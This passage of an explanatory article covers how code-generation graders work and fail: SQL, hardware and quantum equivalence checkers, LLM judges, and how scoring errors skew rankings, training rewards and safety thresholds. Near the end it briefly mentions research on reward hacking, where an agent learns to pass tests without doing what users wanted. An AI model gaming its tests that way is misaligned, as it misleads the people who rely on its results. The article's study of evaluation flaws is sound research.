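Equivalence checkers also can't process every query. SpotIt could handle at least 93% of the relevant BIRD queries, but only 51% to 61% of those from the harder Spider 2.0. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) found that formal checkers couldn't process at least 20% of the queries on most benchmarks, and at least 95% on one, SEDE. Up to 24% of the checkers' counterexamples were spurious. In one case, two queries gave different results on MySQL but the same result on SQLite, so equivalence can depend on the database software.

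Developers have nevertheless started to use these tools in training. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) uses VeriEQL as a second check on queries whose results already match the reference's. The check is limited to 30 seconds and two rows per table, which is enough to detect a difference that appears when two rows tie.

### Equivalence checking for hardware

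Chip designers have used equivalence checkers for decades, so Verilog is a natural place to apply them to generated code. The checker gives both designs the same inputs and uses a solver to determine whether any pair of outputs can differ. If the two designs store the same information in matching registers, the checker only has to compare their logic for one clock cycle. If the generated design stores its state differently, the checker has to analyze whole sequences of cycles, which is much harder. Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues use formal verification to grade generated designs in *VeriThoughts* (2025), a dataset and benchmark for models that write Verilog.

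### How hard quantum circuits are to compare

The direct way to compare two quantum circuits is to build both unitaries. For n qubits, each has 4ⁿ entries, and a complex number normally takes 16 bytes. (MiB, GiB and TiB are the binary versions of megabytes, gigabytes and terabytes.)

| Qubits | One full unitary | One column |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 MiB | 16 KiB |
| 15 | 16 GiB | 512 KiB |
| 20 | 16 TiB | 16 MiB |

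A grader can avoid storing the whole matrix by comparing one column at a time, as long as it checks that the phase difference is the same in every column. Time then becomes the limit. The matrix for a twenty-qubit circuit has about a million columns, so simulating one circuit on all of them at a hundredth of a second each would take about three hours. Neither memory nor time is a problem for a benchmark such as *Quantum Circuit Vision*, whose circuits have at most ten qubits.

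Theory suggests that no method will be fast for every larger circuit. *Bridge of Ψ's* (Hofstetter, Yeh and Murali, 2026) notes that deciding exact equivalence is coNP-hard, because a circuit can encode a logic puzzle by flipping an extra qubit only when the other qubits hold a solution. Such a circuit is equivalent to an empty one exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

In *Non-Identity Check is QMA-Complete* (2005), Dominik Janzing, Pawel Wocjan and Thomas Beth proved that a related problem about approximate equivalence is QMA-complete. The problem is to decide whether a quantum circuit does almost nothing, up to global phase, or differs noticeably from doing nothing, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. Comparing two circuits reduces to this problem by running the first circuit and then the second in reverse.

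QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, contains problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof in the form of a quantum state that a quantum computer can check quickly. "Complete" means this problem is as hard as any in the class. So if two circuits differ noticeably, some quantum state can demonstrate it, but deciding whether such a state exists probably takes exponential time in the worst case, even on a quantum computer. The result doesn't imply that the circuits people write in practice are hard to compare.

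### Checking circuits without the full matrix

Most quantum checkers start with a miter, which is one circuit followed by the inverse of the other. The circuits are equivalent exactly when the miter does nothing except perhaps add a global phase. The last gate of the first circuit sits next to the inverse of the last gate of the second, so a checker can work outwards from there and cancel matching gates, which may leave very little to compute if the circuits are similar.

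**Decision diagrams** store a matrix compactly by dividing it into quarters, dividing each quarter again, and so on, keeping only one copy of any repeated block. In the identity matrix, which represents doing nothing, two quarters are smaller identity matrices and the other two are all zeros. For 20 qubits, its diagram therefore needs only about 20 nodes, while the full matrix takes 16 TiB. But if blocks rarely repeat halfway through the calculation, the diagram can grow almost as large as the matrix.

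**ZX-calculus rewriting** turns the miter into a network of nodes and wires, then replaces small patterns with simpler equivalent ones. For example, two identical CNOTs in a row disappear. If only bare wires remain, the circuits are equivalent. If the checker runs out of rules to apply before that, the result is inconclusive, because the circuits may differ or a different sequence of rules might have worked.

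Simulating two circuits on chosen inputs is the quickest way to show that they aren't equivalent. The chain and branched GHZ circuits give different outputs on half of the basis inputs, so ten random ones would all miss the difference with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Basis inputs can't expose every mistake, though. A Grover oracle differs from an empty circuit only by a sign on one basis input, and a comparison that ignores global phase will miss it. The checker has to use a superposition of basis inputs, which turns the sign into a relative phase.

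### Checkers that get stuck or give wrong answers

*Quantum Circuit Equivalence Checking* (Ricciardi, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) reports two small circuits that PyZX, a ZX-calculus tool, could not confirm are equivalent, although both swap two qubits if a third is 1. Their unitaries are only 8 × 8, so comparing them directly would have settled the question at once.

QCEC, from the Munich Quantum Toolkit, combines all three methods. It made a more serious mistake on circuits that measure a qubit partway through. These have no single unitary, but a checker can often postpone the measurement. For instance, if a program applies a gate only when the stored result is 1, the measured qubit can control the gate directly, and the measurement can come at the end. Ricciardi and colleagues tested QCEC on 169 pairs, each with an ordinary circuit and an equivalent one that had such measurements. QCEC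 confirmed none and wrongly reported that 27 were not equivalent. After the researchers used their own software to postpone the measurements, it confirmed 151 pairs, which suggests its handling of the measurements was the main problem.

In *Structure-Aware Quantum Circuit Equivalence Checking via Sparse Pauli Propagation*, Xia, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared a new checker with three others. They made most of the non-equivalent pairs by deleting a gate, reversing a CNOT or changing a rotation slightly. The largest circuits had 512 qubits, and each checker had five minutes per pair. The table shows the combined results for 434 pairs.

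| Checker | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues' | 419 | 0 | 15 |
| Quokka# | 298 | 53 | 83 |
| QCEC | 281 | 63 | 90 |
| QuPRS | 175 | 141 | 118 |

One of the new checker's methods works out how each circuit transforms 2n simple operations, an X and a Z on each of the n qubits. If the two circuits transform all of them identically, they are equivalent. Gates such as H, S and CNOT keep each operation simple however long the circuit is, so large GHZ circuits are easy to compare. Other rotations can turn one operation into a sum of several, and these sums can grow exponentially.

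All the wrong answers in the table are false acceptances, and some would be harmless in grading. In 70 of the pairs, the only difference was a rotation error of 10⁻⁷ radians. The new checker caught all 70, QCEC caught 21, Quokka# caught 4 and QuPRS caught none. An error that small can't change the probability of any measurement result by more than about one in twenty million, so most graders should accept the circuit. But QuPRS wrongly accepted 108 pairs in the set that contains these 70, so at least 38 involved larger changes.

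No checker was fastest on every circuit pair. On one pair of 10-qubit circuits, the new checker took 0.07 seconds and the other three timed out, although each full unitary would have needed only 16 MiB of memory. On a 16-qubit pair, QCEC took 0.05 seconds and the new checker took 29 seconds. A grader should probably compare the unitaries of small circuits directly and try several checkers on large ones.

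### Why "undecided" has to be a separate verdict

Xia and colleagues' checker calculates how far apart two circuits are and how large its rounding errors could be. It returns "equivalent" if the circuits are within the tolerance even after allowing for these errors, and "not equivalent" if they are outside the tolerance even after the same allowance. Otherwise, including when it runs out of time, it returns "undecided".

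A grader that treats undecided programs as wrong will reject some correct programs, probably more often when their design is unusual. The checker can quickly simplify the miter when a circuit closely follows the reference, but it may have too much left to compute when a correct circuit has a different structure. The grader would then still penalise structural difference, which equivalence checking is meant to ignore.

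Treating undecided programs as correct causes false acceptances instead. SpotIt does this by letting a query keep its pass if the checker times out or can't process it. The effect was small on BIRD but potentially large on Spider 2.0, where SpotIt couldn't process 39% to 49% of the queries. If the grader reports undecided cases separately, evaluators can send those programs to another checker or a person.

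How much an undecided result matters also depends on what the checker is for. Hofstetter and colleagues' system generates 64 shorter versions of a circuit at a time, so a user could discard any that a checker couldn't confirm. But if a benchmark collects only one program per task, discarding an unconfirmed program leaves that task without a result.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

A language model can give an answer even for code that no formal checker supports. In EquiBench, Li and colleagues give the model two programs and a definition of equivalence for that kind of program, and tell it to answer only "Yes" or "No". The benchmark has 2,400 pairs, half of them equivalent, so guessing scores 50%. The best of 17 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0%. Models did best on Python programs with renamed variables and much worse on CUDA code for graphics processors, where the equivalent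 versions have reorganised loops and memory.

In newer tests, how well models judge equivalence depends heavily on the programs. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) makes one to five small edits to short Python programs. Qwen3-235B judged 99.7% of the pairs correctly when it reasoned step by step, but only 86% to 88% when it didn't. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that different people wrote for the same contest problem. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97% on a benchmark of small edits, but 80% to 93% on pairs of contest programs in the same language. Results on independently written programs are a better guide to grading, since a generated program is rarely an edited copy of the reference.

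Overall accuracy can hide a strong preference for one answer, so the next table separates the two kinds of pair.

| Programs | Model | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiBench, CUDA | o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| EquiBench, assembly | o3-mini | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| Contest programs, Python | o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Contest programs, Python | GPT-OSS-20B | 66% | 93% |
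| Contest programs, Python | Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 7% |
| SCRBench | GPT-4.1-nano | 11.6% | 99.3% |

As a grader, o3-mini would have rejected almost three quarters of the correct CUDA programs, while Llama 3.1 8B would have accepted nearly every program. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are probably better, but anyone who uses a model as a judge should measure how often it rejects correct programs and how often it accepts incorrect ones.

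The evidence that models are biased towards judging similar-looking programs equivalent is mixed. Li and colleagues attribute the rejection of the CUDA programs to their heavy restructuring. They also took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted one of the commands that make parallel threads wait for each other. This made the programs inequivalent, but o3-mini still judged them equivalent and identified the problem only after a hint. Sun and colleagues likewise found that similarity partly influenced o4-mini's answers. But GPT-4.1-nano rejected most equivalent pairs in SCRBench even though they differed by only a few edits, so a bias towards similar code can't explain all the errors.

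Language models can also compare programs when there is no reference. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, generated ten more answers to each programming task and had a language model judge whether each was equivalent to the original answer. Frequent disagreement suggests the original is wrong. Combined with other signals, these judgments ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 85% to 89% of the time, which is accurate enough to choose programs for review but not to grade them.

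Asking a model to find a counterexample can make its judgments worse. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tests a prompt that tells the model to imagine a database on which two SQL queries differ. The model wrongly rejected about 32% of correct queries, perhaps because the prompt led it to invent a difference. A grader could avoid this by having the model write out the database and then running both queries on it, as SpotIt does with its solver's counterexamples. If the results matched, the grader would discard the counterexample.

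## Whether scoring errors cancel out when models are compared or trained

All the graders described so far make mistakes, but people who compare models may not need exact scores. If a strict test suite rejects one in ten correct programs from every model, all the scores are too low, but the best model still comes first. Supporters of imperfect metrics often rely on this argument, and it is sound as long as the errors affect every model equally.

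### When errors cancel

Suppose that a model truly solves a share p of the tasks. Let r be the share of its correct programs that the grader rejects, and a the share of its wrong programs that the grader accepts. Its score is

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − r − a).

If r and a are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a model with a higher p gets a higher s, so the ranking is correct, but the gaps between models shrink. With r = 10% and a = 5%, models that solve 80% and 70% of the tasks score 73% and 64.5%, so a gap of 10 points becomes 8.5.

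Suppose that models A and B each solve 80% of the tasks, and the grader accepts no wrong programs. A writes code much like the reference solutions, and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of its correct programs. B usually uses other designs, and the grader wrongly rejects 25% of its correct programs. A scores 76% and B scores 60%, although they are equally good. Even if B solved every task in its usual style, it would score 75%, still below A's 76%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would reduce the random error in both scores, which would only make the false difference look more certain.

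When the scorer accepts no incorrect programs, a model's expected score is p(1 − r), where p is the share of its programs that are correct and r is the share of those correct programs that the scorer rejects. If two models have the same r, the better one still scores higher. If the better model has a higher r, it stays ahead only if its lead in p is large enough to make up for the extra rejections.

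A grader can treat all models identically on every task and still have a different r for each. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks have tests that reject every correct program. One model solves 60 of the 80 sound tasks and all 20 broken ones, so it solves 80 but scores 60. Another solves 70 sound tasks and 5 broken ones, so it solves 75 but scores 70. The weaker model scores higher because most of its failures are on the broken tasks, where correct solutions earn no credit.

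Error rates are most likely to be equal when a task leaves little room for choice. *Position* (2026), which argues for changing how coding agents are tested, accepts grading against a single reference only when the task is specified so tightly that the agent must make the same decisions as the reference's programmer. Real work is rarely specified that tightly, since developers also ask agents to design interfaces or choose between architectures.

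### CodeBLEU and test results side by side

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) scored the same programs with tests and with CodeBLEU, the similarity score that combines text, syntax trees and data flow. The 1,651 problems came from CodeNet, IBM's collection of programming-contest problems and solutions, and each has between 3 and 10 tests. Six models wrote five programs per problem in each of five languages.

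Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU may penalise correct programs that differ in approach from the references. To reduce this, they compare each program with up to 250 reference solutions and keep the highest score. They considered using CodeBLEU only on incorrect programs, but each model would then be scored on a different set of problems, and models that failed the longer ones would be at a disadvantage. They defend keeping the metric partly because models' overall CodeBLEU scores broadly agree with their test results.

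Their published averages partly support this. They allow 60 comparisons between two models in the same language, excluding Rust, which the CodeBLEU software doesn't fully support. The model that passes more tests has the higher CodeBLEU score in 50 of these, the same score in 5 and a lower score in 5. But 32 of the 60 compare a commercial model with a much weaker open one, and CodeBLEU ranks all of those correctly. In the other 28, where the models are closer, it ranks only 18 correctly.

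The results for the two commercial models, both from 2025, show what CodeBLEU can miss. The text match in the last two columns is the part of CodeBLEU that compares runs of tokens.

| Language | Tests passed, GPT-4.1-mini | Tests passed, Gemini 2.0 Flash | CodeBLEU, GPT | CodeBLEU, Gemini | Text match, GPT | Text match, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 70% | 57% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
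| C++ | 68% | 57% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Java | 69% | 59% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| C | 65% | 56% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1-mini passes 9 to 13 percentage points more of the tests than Gemini in all four languages, yet their CodeBLEU scores are almost equal. Gemini's text is closer to the references in every language, but its programs time out far more often, on 20% of the Python tests against 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. The extra timeouts are enough to explain roughly the whole gap in pass rates in each language. A slow program can look very similar to a fast one, so a similarity score is unlikely to detect the difference.

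CodeBLEU also failed to reflect an improvement from feedback. When Nogueira and colleagues told the models why their programs had failed and gave them two chances to fix the code, pass@1 rose by about five points on average. CodeBLEU hardly changed, because most of the successful repairs were small, such as adding a missing import.

### Hidden names and the ranking of agents

Running tests doesn't guarantee equal error rates either, because a test can require the same names the reference uses. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much this affects coding agents. Ding calls it a "specification-oracle gap" when a test depends on something the task description leaves out, such as the name of a constant, the path to a module or the exact text of a message.

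Ding built a tool that looks for these gaps by analysing the tests without running them. It works in five programming languages and classifies every name, path and fixed value that a scored test depends on. On data held back for checking the tool, 89.2% of the gaps it reported were real (precision), and it found 92.9% of the real gaps (recall).

Ding then applied the tool to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones, and to 35 published runs by coding agents. In 25 of the milestones, at least one test needs a name or path that the task doesn't state and an agent can't infer. Among build units, the pieces of a project that compile together, those with one of these hidden dependencies failed in 80.6% of runs, and comparable units without one failed in 48.4%.

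Units with hidden names passed in 19.4% of runs, and units without them passed in 51.6%. If the two groups were otherwise equally difficult, the hidden names would have prevented about 62% of the passes the agents should have had on the first group. But a unit that introduces new names may also need more new code, which would make it harder anyway, and the comparison alone can't separate these explanations.

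Ding tested this more directly by withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled. The rest of the solution was unchanged, so the missing name must have caused the failure. An agent could therefore do everything else right and still fail, though the experiment doesn't measure how many of the agents' failed programs were otherwise correct.

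The overall ranking of the agents still held when Ding removed the affected tests. This is good evidence for the defence of imperfect metrics, at least on this benchmark. The errors did not affect all agents equally, because they shifted scores within individual projects and favoured agents that reproduced the original developers' names, but the differences in skill were apparently large enough to preserve the overall order. The ranking is less reliable for choosing an agent for one kind of project, where the shifts in scores may not average out.

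Ding also examined four other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks had gaps when the descriptions were release notes or language-model summaries. Benchmarks whose makers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests had almost no gaps. How much a gap lowers the score also depends on the grader. If one missing name stops a whole unit from compiling, the agent fails every test in it, whereas a grader that can run the tests separately might fail the agent on only one.

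Benchmark makers can equalise the errors by telling every agent the required names, and Ding released additions to the task descriptions for this purpose. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) distinguishes names an agent needs to fit the required interface from names that reveal how the reference works and so spare the agent part of the design work.

### False acceptances and close races

A ranking can be stable overall while the top places, which are the ones people notice, change. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 code changes from the 30 highest-scoring agents, all of which the original tests had accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these changes (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

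That agent lost about 21% of its passes, only slightly more than the average. With the average loss, it would have scored 63.2%, one point higher than it did. So an agent can lose several places without an unusually high error rate if its rivals are close behind. The stronger tests may have wrongly rejected some solutions, but the case still shows that changing the test suite can change which agent ranks first.

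False acceptances also tend to raise weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a visible set of tests and scored the results on hidden tests. Scores dropped more from the visible tests to the hidden ones for weaker models. Those models' wrong programs may be especially likely to pass the visible tests, but the formula for s predicts a larger drop even if they aren't. If a grader accepts 10% of every model's wrong programs, a model that solves 80% of the tasks gains two points and one that solves 40% gains six, because it writes more wrong programs.

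### When the score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Scoring errors can do harm here even if they affect every model equally, because the grader may be more accurate on some of a model's answers than on others.

*SWE-RL* (2025) trained a model to repair software by rewarding code changes that resembled the developers' fix. The reward is the sequence similarity between the two changes, from 0 to 1. Like other similarity scores, it needs no test runs and gives partial credit.

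To test whether partial credit helped, the researchers trained another version of the model with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the developers' fix and 0 for anything else. Both versions learned the required answer format about equally well, but the one trained with the similarity reward made better repairs when given the files that needed changing. The average exact-match reward was still about zero at the end of training, so the model trained with it had almost never received a signal that one answer was better than another.

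*SWE-RL* plausibly attributes the difference to the similarity reward's ability to capture partial correctness. Because both rewards in this experiment measure similarity to a reference, the result shows that a graded measure works better than an all-or-nothing one, but not whether similarity works better than tests.

A reward based on similarity can also be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. One common measure counts the characters that match in order, doubles that number and divides it by the total length of both texts. With the palindrome check `return s == s[::-1]` as the reference again, the wrong version with `!=` gets a reward of 0.95, and the correct version with `reversed` gets 0.51. If the model wrote both, training would push it towards the wrong one.

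Tests that require the reference's details can have a milder version of this effect, and training can amplify it. Suppose a model solves every task, half the time in the reference's style and half the time in another. The grader rejects 5% of the programs in the reference's style and 25% of the others. A developer keeps the programs that pass, retrains the model on them and repeats the process. If the model reproduces the mix of styles it was trained on, each round multiplies the ratio of reference-like programs to other programs by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27.

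| Rounds of training | Programs in the reference's style | Programs in other styles | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% | 90% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 93% |

Every program in this example is correct throughout training. The pass rate rises by eight points only because the model learns to write programs the grader is more likely to pass. The same error rates would affect the scores once in a comparison of two models, but their effect compounds during training.

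Rewards based on what a program does avoid penalising it for being designed differently from the reference. For example, Quasar's reward for matching the reference's output distribution would give both the chain and star GHZ circuits full marks, whichever was the reference. But it would also give full marks to the GHZ circuit with the wrong sign, and a model may learn to exploit any such gap during training. Zhao and colleagues study this problem, called reward hacking, in which an agent learns to pass the tests without doing what the user wanted.

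The loss of variety in the table is inferred from arithmetic, not measured. The reward experiment in *SWE-RL* measured repair quality and answer format, but not how many different designs the model used. Real training may differ from the simple process in the example. Some methods limit how far a model can move from its starting point, which would slow the drift, and a model may return to other designs when the usual one doesn't fit the task.

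A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a similarity reward and one with behavioural tests, and count the different correct designs each produces. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Nogueira and colleagues found that allowing five attempts instead of one raised the models' pass rates by no more than about 12 points, and took this as a sign that the programs weren't very diverse. But extra attempts also add little if the remaining problems are too hard, and solving an easy problem in several different ways doesn't raise the pass rate.

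### Scores that feed into decisions

A correct ranking is enough to choose the best model, but many decisions depend on the scores themselves. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director needs to know whether the model is good enough for the job, and it could be better than its rivals without being good enough.

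Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the results of any review, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI published the findings of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out, so others can't use the audit to calculate the second score. Removing broken tasks also changes the mix of tasks, which is a good reason to publish both scores.

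Safety decisions also depend on absolute levels of ability. OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs. In its July audit, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The framework also involves forecasting, and OpenAI had already described tracking progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of it.

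False rejections are the more worrying error here because they make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model can solve 70% of a set of tasks. Models A and B from the earlier example both solve 80%, but B scores 60%, so the developer wouldn't add safeguards to it. If the false-rejection rate were 25% for both models, the error would cancel out when they were compared, but both would score 60% and the developer would wrongly leave both without safeguards.

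False acceptances and remembered solutions raise scores instead. A model's score on a flawed benchmark such as SWE-Bench Pro could therefore be too high or too low, and the share of broken tasks alone isn't enough to tell which.

A developer can estimate the error by having people examine a random sample of each model's rejected programs. In a sample of 50 from each model, they should find about 8 correct programs from A and 25 from B. The grader rejected 40% of B's programs, so if half of those are correct, B's score should rise by about 20 points, to 80%. The developer would also need to check a sample of accepted programs if the grader might have accepted incorrect ones. But when a model scores just below a safety threshold, it makes sense to read the rejected programs first, because any ability the grader missed will be in those programs.
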